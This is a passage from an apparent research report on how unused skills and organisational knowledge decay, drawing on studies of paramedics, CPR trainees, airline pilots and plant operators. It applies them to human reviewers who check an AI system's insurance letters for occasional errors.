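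When David and Brachet treated each ambulance company as a single unit, as the shipyard studies do, they found that it kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, or 24% over a year. When they separated the people who stayed from those who left, they found that the company kept 77% of the stayers' experience each quarter but only 37% of the leavers'. It presumably kept some of the leavers' experience because they had set up routines and taught colleagues.

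They attribute about 62% of organisational forgetting to turnover and 38% to individual skill decay. This split assumes that a novice replaces an average paramedic, so it applies to a single departure. Across a whole company, the split depends on how many people leave. Suppose ten reviewers share 100 failures' worth of experience equally, and the ambulance rates apply to them. If nobody leaves, 77 remain after a quarter. If three people leave, 65 remain, and skill decay accounts for 23 of the 35 lost.

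The number of departures is also a poor measure of what a team has lost. David and Brachet found that hiring and departure rates added little information to the company-level model once they had accounted for differences between areas. A company that loses a veteran has the same turnover rate as one that loses a recent hire. A manager of reviewers would do better to record which failures each person has dealt with.

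Paramedics, like the contract reviewer, lose experience much faster than they lose speed. In the ambulance data, 50% more experience shortened a run by only about 40 seconds. By the same estimates, a paramedic who went a year without a trauma run would lose about three-quarters of their experience but take only about two minutes longer. This is partly because the 36 minutes include driving, which practice can shorten only so much. A reviewer's catch rate might be far more sensitive to lost experience than a paramedic's speed, or it might be less sensitive. λ alone is not enough to predict which, because the effect on performance also depends on the slope of the learning curve.

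The ambulance records also bear on whether reading sound letters counts as practice. Paramedics handle medical emergencies, such as strokes and cardiac arrests, as well as trauma, and some of the procedures overlap. Yet David and Brachet found little sign that experience with medical calls made paramedics faster at trauma calls. If so little carries over between two kinds of emergency, a reviewer can't assume that reading thousands of sound letters will keep her good at spotting bad ones. But the estimates for medical experience were imprecise, so David and Brachet could have missed a small benefit.

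All of these rates come from measures of time or labour. David and Brachet cite earlier research that found speed fades more readily than accuracy. This suggests that shipyard rates would exaggerate the loss for someone who reads and judges letters. However, *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality-improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and reports that forgetting also affected quality gains. But a supplier that makes more defective parts has not necessarily become worse at finding them.

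Obsolete knowledge may be the largest part of the loss for people who review AI output, because the systems change so often. Suppose, by analogy with Benkard's aircraft variants, that an insurer updates its letter-writing system twice a year, and after each update only 70% of what the reviewers know about its mistakes still applies. After a year, 49% of their original knowledge is still useful. An economist looking at the team's record would estimate a depreciation rate of about 6% a month, the top of the range given for Thompson's shipyards, even though nobody had left or forgotten anything. The team would need examples of what the new version gets wrong, since refresher training on old failures would only repeat what they still remember.

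### Forgetting between failures

In the shipyard model, every ship counts as practice, but a reviewer may learn much more from a failure than from another sound letter. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tested a similar distinction on organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They counted successful and failed launches separately, compared how much each improved later performance, and let the two kinds of experience depreciate at different rates. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained those lessons longer.

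This supports giving failures more weight than sound letters when counting a reviewer's practice. It may also mean that λ should be higher for failures, in which case the shipyard rates overstate how fast she forgets. However, a failed launch is obvious, and engineers usually investigate it for months and then change the rocket or the procedures, so the lesson can last even if the people involved forget it. Our reviewer's nearest equivalent is a bad letter that she approved and someone later traced back to her. A bad letter that she catches is a success for her, and she learns nothing from one that nobody discovers.

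Drug companies show a less encouraging pattern. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied how these companies shift their attention between safety and innovation. The errors they counted as serious can lead to a drug's withdrawal on safety grounds, a regulator's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on the label. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), companies turned from innovation back to safety after such an error, but their caution declined as time passed. The researchers' explanations for the decline include staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives and complacency when nothing serious has gone wrong for a while. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, models the same rise and decline in the focus on safety after a serious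 error.

The researchers use "forgetting" here to mean a decline in attention. A company's safety staff may be as capable as ever while its executives spend money and meeting time on other things. The equivalent in a reviewer would be reduced effort or a higher threshold for flagging failures, rather than lost skill.

A forgetting model that counts only failures as practice would also fit this pattern, because it predicts that performance worsens with time since the last failure. The speed of recovery might help to distinguish fading caution from lost skill. Someone who has become less cautious should improve almost as soon as a manager shows her a recent miss, while someone who has lost a skill should need practice.

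*Physician Learning and Forgetting* gives an idea of how long the second kind of recovery can take. When US military surgeons came back from combat deployments, their patients' readmission rates were 48% higher for the first two months, and the surgeons took up to six months to return to their previous level. Obstetricians performed more caesarean sections for up to nine months, which looks more like a lower threshold for operating than a loss of technique.

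If caution does fade with the time since the last failure, better AI systems will make the problem worse. If the insurer's system improved from one bad letter in 2,000 to one in 20,000, the reviewer would see a bad letter about once every two years instead of every fifty working days. A team of ten would still get one every fifty working days between them, so each reviewer could see bad letters as often as before if the team went through every one together. Evidence from the shipyards suggests that this kind of sharing won't happen by itself. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that yards which opened later started out more productive, presumably because they could copy what others had already worked out. But once a yard was running, it did not seem to benefit from what the other yards were learning.

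## Resuscitation and other unused skills: the rate and shape of loss

Production records mix individual forgetting with the effects of staff turnover and design changes. Psychologists can avoid this by training people on a task, keeping them away from it, and retesting them after a known retention interval (the time since they last practised).

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) pooled 1,344 results of this kind from 457 reports. Each result gives the change in performance between the end of training and a later test, in standard deviations. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for speed or a mixture of the two. At 0.08 a month, the average trainee falls to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group within a year.

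People lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The fitted loss starts at 0.25 standard deviations and grows by just under 0.08 a month, so it reaches half of that gain after about 6.5 months. For the LFCM to predict that the contract reviewer loses half of the gain in speed over 13 months, D would have to be about 9,000 working hours, which is at least more believable than the 500 million fitted to the radio data.

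The later part of these curves is based on little data. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. The length of the interval also explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% between speed results. In Bailey's assembly experiment, time away and the amount learned together explained 71% of the variation, but everyone did the same task. An employer who knows only that a reviewer has been away for six months can't predict much from the average rate.

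The skills in this meta-analysis, such as surgery, marksmanship and golf, all involve movement. Tatel deliberately left out letter detection and visual search, probably the tasks closest to a reviewer's work.

Some conditions seemed to slow the loss. Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and complex tasks generally held up better than simple ones. Occasional chances to perform the task during the interval reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, which is large compared with the average monthly loss of 0.08. This is encouraging for a reviewer who occasionally sees a bad letter, but only a tenth of the accuracy results involved such chances, and there was no clear benefit for speed.

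Accuracy also appeared to fade faster when researchers asked people to be quick, or both quick and accurate, than when they asked only for accuracy. Tatel doubts that this reflects a real difference in skill, since people may have balanced speed and accuracy differently at the second test. The accuracy of a reviewer whose manager counts letters per hour could appear to fade faster for the same reason.

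### Speed is a poor guide to accuracy

An earlier meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, also covered tasks without movement. According to Tatel, it found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The average loss was 1.02 on measures of accuracy and 0.33 on measures of speed. Checking letters is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so both comparisons suggest that a reviewer would lose skill faster than the average for motor skills.

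Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only motor skills from the same period. Within a week of training, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with a loss of 1.01 across all tasks and measures in the original. Non-motor tasks may account for much of the early loss in the 1998 analysis. But they included memorising nonsense syllables, which people have little reason to remember, so the 1998 figures may exaggerate how fast a reviewer forgets what an insurance policy covers.

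If accuracy does fade faster than speed, a forgetting curve fitted to inspection times will understate the loss of accuracy, which is the loss that matters. At the average rates, someone who has lost half of her gain in speed after 13 months has kept only about 15% of her gain in accuracy.

That comparison is weak because the monthly rates for speed and accuracy are not statistically different and the two sets of results come from different mixes of tasks. It also conflicts with the earlier research that David and Brachet cited, in which speed faded more readily. Better evidence comes from the 69 studies that measured both, where the correlation between lost speed and lost accuracy was only 0.16. Timing someone is therefore a poor way to estimate how much accuracy she has lost, whichever fades faster on average.

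### When the test restores the skill

In 378 of the 1,352 results in Tatel's dissertation, people did better after the interval than before it. Most of these intervals lasted a week or less, so the second test may have been little more than another practice session. But 122 of these results followed intervals of more than a week, even though skills don't usually improve without practice.

Tatel thinks relearning during the test explains part of this. People recover an old skill much faster than they first learned it, and many studies report only the average over a whole test. Someone who misses the first of ten golf putts by two feet and sinks the rest will seem to have forgotten almost nothing. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) showed this problem in 150 people who returned after a month to air traffic control simulations and search tasks. Different ways of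 measuring and analysing the same performances gave biased estimates of decay, especially when people were relearning.

This affects how an employer should score seeded errors. Suppose the insurance reviewer misses two of the first four bad letters in a test and catches the next sixteen. Her catch rate is 90%, the same as when she started the job, but she caught only half of the letters she met before the test had refreshed her memory. In ordinary work she would meet a single bad letter after months of sound ones, so the first few bad letters in the test are the best guide to how she would do. They are too few to measure one person reliably, so an employer would have to combine early results from many reviewers or many tests.

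### Three curves through the same point

Knowing when half the gain has gone doesn't settle what happens before or after. Psychologists have mostly described forgetting with exponential curves, which remove a constant share each month, or power curves, which fall steeply and then flatten. Some well-learned material seems to fade in a straight line. Here are all three, with t in months and each set to leave half of the gain in accuracy at 6.5 months:

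- Exponential: 0.5^(t/6.5)
- Power: (1 + t)^(−0.344)
- Straight line: 1 − t/13

The last column of the table is the line that Tatel actually fitted.

| Months without practice | Exponential | Power | Straight line from 100% | Tatel's fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 90% | 79% | 92% | 78% |
| 3 | 73% | 62% | 77% | 68% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 12 | 28% | 41% | 8% | 20% |
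| 24 | 8% | 33% | none | none |

The choice of curve changes the retraining schedule as well as the forecast. An employer who wanted reviewers to keep at least 80% of what they had gained would retrain them after about four weeks if loss follows the power curve, nine if it follows the exponential and eleven if it follows the straight line.

The power form here is only illustrative. Adding 1 to t keeps the formula defined at t = 0, but it makes the result depend on the unit of time. With t in weeks, the curve through the same halfway point leaves 44% after a year instead of 41%.

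Tatel concluded that skills decline in a straight line. Curves fitted no better for speed or mixed measures. They fitted better for accuracy, but implied that performance would eventually start to recover without practice, so Tatel rejected them. But a straight line can't be right for long, because at 24 months it predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations from a gain of 1.49, which would leave people worse than before training. The line also has a sixth of the gain already missing at zero months. People may lose skill quickly in the first days and more slowly afterwards, which a straight line can only represent by starting too low.

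### What an average does to the curve

A group's average forgetting curve may not match that of anyone in the group. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers lose 5% and 30% of their remaining skill each month. Their average skill falls by 17.5% in the first month but by less than 6% in the thirteenth, because by then the faster forgetter has almost none left to lose. The average flattens like a power curve even though each reviewer's skill declines exponentially. Meta-analyses are also harder to interpret because their short and long intervals often come from different tasks.

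The same thing can happen within one person. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, point out that a test records whether someone can recall an item, not how strong the memory is. They suppose that people recall an item only if its strength is above some cut-off. If someone has learned 100 items to varying strengths and all of them weaken steadily, few drop below the cut-off at first, then many do in quick succession, and the last few follow gradually. The score therefore falls slowly, then fast, then slowly again, even though each memory fades at a constant rate.

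They tested this on 99 people who learned pairs of unrelated words. They counted only the pairs that people had already recalled once, so every memory started above the cut-off. People then recalled 96% of these pairs after 2 other items, 91% after 20 and 66% after 80. The loss sped up from about 0.25 to about 0.42 percentage points per intervening item, which neither a simple exponential nor a power curve would predict.

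This result comes from word pairs tested over minutes, so it is little evidence of how long a reviewer's knowledge lasts. But it suggests how a high catch rate could mislead an employer. If a reviewer has learned thirty kinds of mistake about equally well, her memory of all thirty could weaken for months while she still catches nearly everything, and then she could start missing many of them at around the same time.

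### How fast resuscitation skills fade

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) consists of chest compressions and rescue breaths for someone whose heart has stopped. Most people who learn it seldom or never use it, and it is one of the best-documented skills of this kind because training manikins can measure the depth and rate of every compression.

Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, tested nursing students at ten American schools, all of whom held certificates in basic life support. The pass mark was 75 out of 100. On average, the groups scored between 55 and 62 for compressions and between 16 and 23 for rescue breaths. The trial had no scores from the day the students earned their certificates, so these results can't show how quickly they forgot. Some of them may never have reached 75 on this equipment.

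Studies that recorded a starting score show some loss within weeks. In *Knowledge and Skill Retention of In-Service versus Preservice Nursing Professionals*, nurses' performance had begun to decline six weeks after a course in paediatric CPR, though it was still well above its level before the course. Research on CPR has also found that practical skill fades faster than knowledge of the procedure. This fits poorly with the 1998 finding that skill at cognitive tasks fades faster, and it suggests that reviewers may remember a policy's rules but be unable to apply them to a letter.

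*The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method* summarises the longest series, a cross-sectional study of 205 medical students. Average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. A straight line from 100% through the 18-month figure would give 39% at 42 months, while an exponential through the same point would give 50% and the power curve 68%. The straight line fits worst, and the flattening at the end favours something like a power curve. But a cross-sectional study compares different students at each interval, and some of what they could still do may not have depended on the course.

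These students kept far more of the skill than the average rates from the meta-analysis would suggest. The same source mentions advice to retrain after 18 to 24 months to keep 70% of the skill. Other researchers recommend much shorter intervals. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of paediatric CPR retraining, found no agreed interval but reported the best results from refreshers at least monthly, some only two minutes long. Part of the disagreement is about standards, since someone who has kept 70% of a skill may still fail a demanding test.

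Performing CPR in real emergencies may also help people retain the skill. In *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, a study of novice nurses, those who had performed CPR in an actual cardiac arrest had about 4.5 times the odds of passing the skills test. The estimate is imprecise (plausible range 1.6 to 12.5), and nurses who attend a cardiac arrest may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

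### Spacing

The nursing students then completed four training sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. At the fourth session, before receiving any further help, those who had trained daily scored 90 for compressions and 88 for rescue breaths, compared with 81 and 68 for those who had trained quarterly. Based on these scores alone, an employer would choose daily training.

In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) found that students who had trained daily or weekly later got worse at compressions, by 0.44 standard deviations at three months and 0.38 at six. Those who had trained monthly or quarterly showed no significant drop at either point, and the early advantage of frequent training disappeared. People retain a skill better when they spread out their practice,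 which psychologists call the spacing effect.

These scores are a rough check on the meta-analysis. Tatel's line for accuracy predicts losses of 0.48 at three months and 0.72 at six. For the students with closely spaced training, the predicted loss is close at three months but too large at six. The predictions are wrong for the other students. Relearning is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because Oermann and colleagues used the score from the start of each session, before any coaching.

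### An equation for scheduling refreshers

The Predictive Performance Equation, which Walsh, Gluck, Jastrzembski and colleagues set out in 2018, tries to predict one person's score from the dates and results of her earlier practice. Gluck, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, give it in this form:

activation = (N + a)^0.1 × T^(−d)

Activation stands for how available the skill is. N is the number of practice sessions, and *a* accounts for experience from before the records began. T is the weighted average age of the sessions. A session of age t_i gets a weight proportional to t_i^(−0.6), so recent sessions count for more.

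The decay rate d depends on spacing:

d = decay intercept + decay slope × average of 1/ln(lag)

A lag is the gap between one session and the next. Longer lags make 1/ln(lag) smaller, so skill fades more slowly after widely spaced practice. With lags in seconds, 1/ln(lag) averages 0.088 for daily sessions and 0.063 for quarterly ones. But spacing also raises T, because the sessions go further back, and this has the opposite effect. Six months after the last of four sessions, T is about 181 days for someone who trained daily and 294 days for someone who trained quarterly. Whether spacing helps overall depends on how much it lowers d.

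A final step turns activation into a score between 0 and 1:

performance = 1 / (1 + exp((cut-off − activation) / scale))

Gluck and colleagues estimate the decay intercept, the decay slope, the cut-off and *a* separately for each person. Four quantities are a lot to estimate from a handful of scores, so they start from values typical of people in an earlier CPR study and adjust them as that person's results come in. The LFCM has no comparable spacing term, so it would give much the same prediction for four sessions in a week as for four sessions in a year if the break afterwards was the same.

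In the second phase of the nursing trial, some students had refreshers every three or six months, while others had them on dates set by a scheduling tool built on this model. The tool's schedule was meant to keep each student's compression score at 75 or above, with intervals ranging from one week to six months.

| | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Scheduled by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions over the year | 4 | 2 | 3.28 on average |
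| Compressions after a year | better than 6-monthly | worst | better than 6-monthly |
| Rescue breaths after a year | better than 6-monthly | worst | not clearly different from 3-monthly |
| Spread of compression scores | wider | wider | narrowest |

The narrow spread is the tool's best result, because a refresher schedule should keep everyone from becoming dangerously rusty, and an average can hide those who are. About half of the students in this group needed only two sessions in the year, while 4% needed the maximum of ten. A fixed schedule would have wasted the time of students who needed two sessions and given too little practice to those who needed ten.

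The trial doesn't show that the equation itself was responsible. At the first follow-up, most of the intervals it set were close to one week or six months. A simpler rule, such as calling students back after a week if they failed and after six months if they passed, might have produced similar results, but the trial didn't test one. Only 225 of the 475 students completed the year, mostly because others graduated and moved away. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study, and three of its five authors are named inventors on the tool's patents.

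Fixed schedules may also do better in other settings. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) found no difference between training every three months and every six. The estimated average scores were about 96 and 95, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### Predicting one person's score

Good scheduling doesn't require accurate forecasts, but they would still be useful to the reviewer's employer. Gluck and colleagues gave the equation a harder test with young Germans who had taken CPR training for their driving licences. Only two reached the pass mark at the first session, and many scored below 25. A short video and some practice with feedback brought most of them up to standard, and many were still near the maximum after eight weeks. Before anyone took a fourth session, about a year later, the researchers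 published individual predictions for the 35 people who had completed the first three.

The early results show how much the model depends on a measure of each person's starting skill. It overestimated nearly everyone's first score because the people in the earlier study had been better at CPR. The researchers also tried adding the date each person had trained for the licence and assuming a score of 75 at that time, but this made the predictions for the third session worse. An employer who has a reviewer's training date but no record of how well she could catch errors then would have much the same problem.

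*Deconvolving a Complex, Real-Life Task*, by Maaß, Sense and colleagues, later reported that the equation had predicted long-term CPR performance. The abstract gives no error figures, so it doesn't show that the forecasts were precise enough to certify individuals. Participants' scores on tests of rhythm, word-pair learning and general reasoning didn't correlate with how well they performed, learned or retained CPR. If reviewing is similar, an employer can't replace seeded errors with a quick memory test.

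Using the equation for reviewers would require a score as dependable as the manikin's. Sixty compressions give a fairly precise reading in about a minute, but ten seeded errors don't, because a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would often score 70% or 90% by chance. That difference could show up in the model as forgetting. The CPR tests also start with a body on the floor, so they measure whether someone can respond to an emergency she already knows about, while a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong.

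## Pilots and control-room operators: rarely used skill behind automation

Flying an airliner or running a plant is much more like the insurance reviewer's job than performing CPR is. Pilots and plant operators, the people Bainbridge was worried about, spend most of their time watching an automated system that works. When it fails, they have to notice, diagnose the problem and deal with it, and the failures vary too much for them to rehearse a single response.

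### What airline pilots keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew regularly, averaging 17,844 hours in total and 623 in the past year, but automation had done much of that flying. Only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make. None ever practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, although all had learned this in training.

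The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, with the autopilot and flight director both off, they strayed off course once in 48 assignments and missed an assigned speed seven times in 48, compared with four times on full automation. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32.

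The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious error. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next. They still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly.

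The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that normally warns the crew. This tested whether the crew could detect the failures unaided.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
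| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures, but often did too little about them. All five who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

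The insurance reviewer would make a similar mistake if she noticed a letter looked odd but approved it without opening the policy. Training her to spot odd letters wouldn't help. However, 47 out of 48 probably overstates how well pilots would notice failures on an ordinary flight, because these pilots knew researchers were watching them and faced three instrument failures in one day. The results also don't include how often pilots reported a problem when nothing was wrong, so they can't be used to calculate d'.

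It is less clear that the pilots had forgotten anything. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison. Every couple of minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that these pilots habitually leave the flying to the automation and lose the skill through disuse. But an inattentive pilot would also do worse on the test even if her skills were intact, and correlations from 16 people are imprecise.

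Seven of the pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures and not transfer to others. An employer who always planted the same kinds of error in the work a reviewer checks could have the same problem.

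If these weaknesses come from disuse, a single forgetting rate can't describe them. Few of the pilots practised fully manual flying and none practised beacon navigation, yet manual flying held up much better. In the LFCM, each skill would need its own D (the time away that erases it completely). Each would also need its own record of breaks, because a pilot who flew 623 hours last year may not have navigated by beacon for a decade. Similarly, a reviewer might read letters all day and go months without comparing one closely with the wording of a policy.

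### Recent practice and total experience

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) found that total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of how well airline pilots flew a demanding manual exercise in a simulator, although Wright's curve predicts that the most experienced pilots should fly best. Performance did correlate with the number of manual approaches pilots had flown in the past month. After controlling for total hours, pilots with more recent approaches held their speed more steadily on the way in to land (a correlation of 0.44, or about a fifth of the variation).

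Ebbatson also reports that recent practice correlated with 12 aspects of performance and long-term manual experience with only six. The comparison is not quite fair, because the published p-values imply that he used a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for long-term experience. With the two-sided test for both, recent practice correlated with five aspects and long-term experience with six. A better argument for recent practice is that it was related to how steadily the aircraft held its speed, while long-term experience was related only to how the pilots moved the controls. However, these correlations could also arise because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

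In a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016) by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school, total hours or hours on that type of aircraft.

A related study of 57 pilots, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues), includes enough data to try out the models.

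| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Went outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had about 4.5 times as many hours as the first officers, so an 80% learning curve would predict errors 38% smaller. Their typical sideways error was 2.5 times as large. Counting landings instead of hours barely improves the prediction. At their current rates, the captains would have made about 1,000 landings since flight school and the first officers about 900, so Wright's curve would predict almost no difference.

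The depreciation model from the shipyard studies fits better. Once experience has levelled off, it is proportional to the current rate of practice, so the first officers would have 4.9 times as much as the captains. On an 80% curve, the captains' errors would be about 67% larger. The observed gap is in the same direction but bigger, and matching it would take a curve of about 67%. As long as experience has levelled off in both groups, the prediction is the same for any λ (the share of experience retained each month). The comparison therefore supports the idea that old practice counts for less, but it can't show how quickly that practice fades.

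The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

Different standards probably explain part of the gap between the 26% failure rate and the finding by Casner and colleagues that hand-flying was mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted a course deviation only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the captains had a tighter limit of one dot. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, whereas an airline assigned nearly all of Haslbeck's. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard required for their licence. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that these pilots had also rated their own skills higher than their performance justified, so an employer probably shouldn't rely on reviewers to say when they are getting rusty.

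Total experience does seem to matter for less experienced pilots. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots in which performance improved with total flight time and worsened with years since certification. Wright's curve may be consistent with this, because it is nearly flat by 15,000 hours and differences in recent practice could easily hide any benefit from further experience.

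### After months without flying

The pilots in these studies were all still flying. Older experiments, mostly for the US military and space programme, examined what happens when people stop flying. In the best known, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, people learned to fly on instruments and then did no flying for four months. They kept most of their ability to handle the controls but forgot a good deal of the procedures. Gawron notes that the loss was greater for emergency procedures than for procedures that involved actively flying the aircraft.

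Other studies in the review disagree about the shape of the loss:

- In simulated spaceflight, control of the vehicle declined only moderately for about three months. Procedures were much worse after one month and worse again after four.
- In another set of simulated space missions, performance fell in a straight line over breaks of 30, 90 and 120 days.
- Among 15 naval aviators making simulated carrier landings, those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those still flying, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than that.

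The linear decline over four months and the plateau after a year could both fit a forgetting curve that eventually flattens, as the LFCM's does. But a sample of 15 aviators split into three groups is too small to rule out further decline in the second year.

The second of these studies also conflicts with the LFCM on how much initial training helps. People who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as those who had trained for 120. With the settings used for the contract reviewer, the LFCM predicts that after twelve weeks away she would take about 21 minutes longer per review, whether she had done 60 or 120 reviews beforehand. Different settings would change the figures, and the study measured a different task, but the comparison suggests that the LFCM underestimates how much thorough initial training reduces forgetting.

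People can also recover quickly. In a 1971 study that Gawron describes, commercial pilots' performance on check flights kept declining until about five and a half years after they qualified. They regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and 90 minutes in the air. Such a refresher works well for someone who knows when she will fly again, but the insurance reviewer can't refresh her skills just before the next bad letter because she doesn't know when it will arrive.

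### Practised and novel faults, eight months later

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, came closer to a reviewer's situation by varying the faults. They trained 25 university students and staff for about six hours to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits, and the trainees had to step in when something broke. Seventeen came back eight months later, with no practice in between, and repeated the same hour-long test.

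People had practised some of the faults, while others were new but of a familiar type. The hardest were control-panel failures, which they had never practised. These disabled the usual way of correcting a problem and could not be repaired, so people had to find another way to keep the cabin safe.

| | First test | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Time outside safe limits: practised faults | 0.4% | 0.9% |
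| Time outside safe limits: novel faults | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Time outside safe limits: control-panel failures | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| Faults wrongly diagnosed at the first attempt | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Time to reach a correct diagnosis | 101 seconds | 122 seconds |

People got worse at the faults they had practised but better at the hardest ones they had not, which no forgetting model predicts. A likely reason is that the researchers had questioned everyone about the control-panel failures after the first test. They were careful not to reveal the answers, but people may have thought about the failures afterwards, or at least learned that they were manageable. People also intervened almost twice as often in the second test.

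The estimated rate of forgetting depends heavily on the measure used. On an 80% learning curve, taking 21% longer to diagnose a fault corresponds to keeping about 56% of one's experience, a loss of around 7% a month. The rise in wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, and the overall share of time outside safe limits fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, which would imply negative forgetting.

Half of the original group had learned to follow set procedures, and the rest had learned how the parts of the system affect one another. After eight months, the procedure group took 43% longer to diagnose faults, while the other group was hardly slower. The procedure group may have spent the extra time consulting the fault-finding guide that everyone had. This difference in speed is some reason to teach reviewers how an AI system tends to go wrong instead of only giving them a checklist, although neither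 group was clearly better at controlling the system.

Most of the differences Sauer and colleagues found were below 0.5 standard deviations, compared with the loss of nearly 0.9 that the pooled decay rates would predict after eight months. But with 17 people, the study could easily have missed a real decline. Participants also had three minutes to warm up and then met a fault about every ten minutes, and alarms warned them when a reading became unsafe. Like the CPR tests, the experiment therefore shows little about whether people would notice a problem unprompted.

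Even in the first test, people spent far more time outside safe limits during control-panel failures than during practised faults. They also misdiagnosed 22.5% of novel faults across the two tests, compared with 8.8% of practised ones. This gap is larger than any effect of eight months of disuse on diagnosis. If reviewing is similar, reviewers may miss more failures because they have never seen that kind before than because they have forgotten it.

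### Which refreshers helped

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three ways to refresh a skill. They ran three studies, each with 80 engineering students, on a simulated waste-water plant. The students spent two hours learning to start it up. One study used a fixed sequence of 13 steps, another added steps that depended on the plant's condition, and the third required two sequences in parallel. A week later, most of them had a refresher of about half an hour:

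- Practice: they repeated the start-up.
- Skill test: they carried out the start-up as a test.
- Symbolic rehearsal: they went through the procedure in their minds or on paper, without performing it.

A control group had no refresher. A week later, everyone started the plant again without help. Refreshers reduced mistakes in all three studies, and practice worked best. The researchers also looked for a "testing effect", known from classroom research, in which recalling material helps people remember it better than studying it again, but they did not find one.

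Employers could use seeded errors to measure reviewers or to train them. If the result carries over to reviewing, a seeded error that is only scored may help a reviewer less than one she also works through as practice. That is a big extrapolation, though, because the students were performing a start-up procedure and knew what they had to do and when to begin.

The two-week gap between training and the final test is also very short. An employer could use these studies to choose a type of refresher but not to decide how often to give it. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) describes a later review in which its researchers concluded that even minor refreshers have an effect. They also found that motivated and experienced people, and those with greater cognitive ability, are more likely to retain complex skills.

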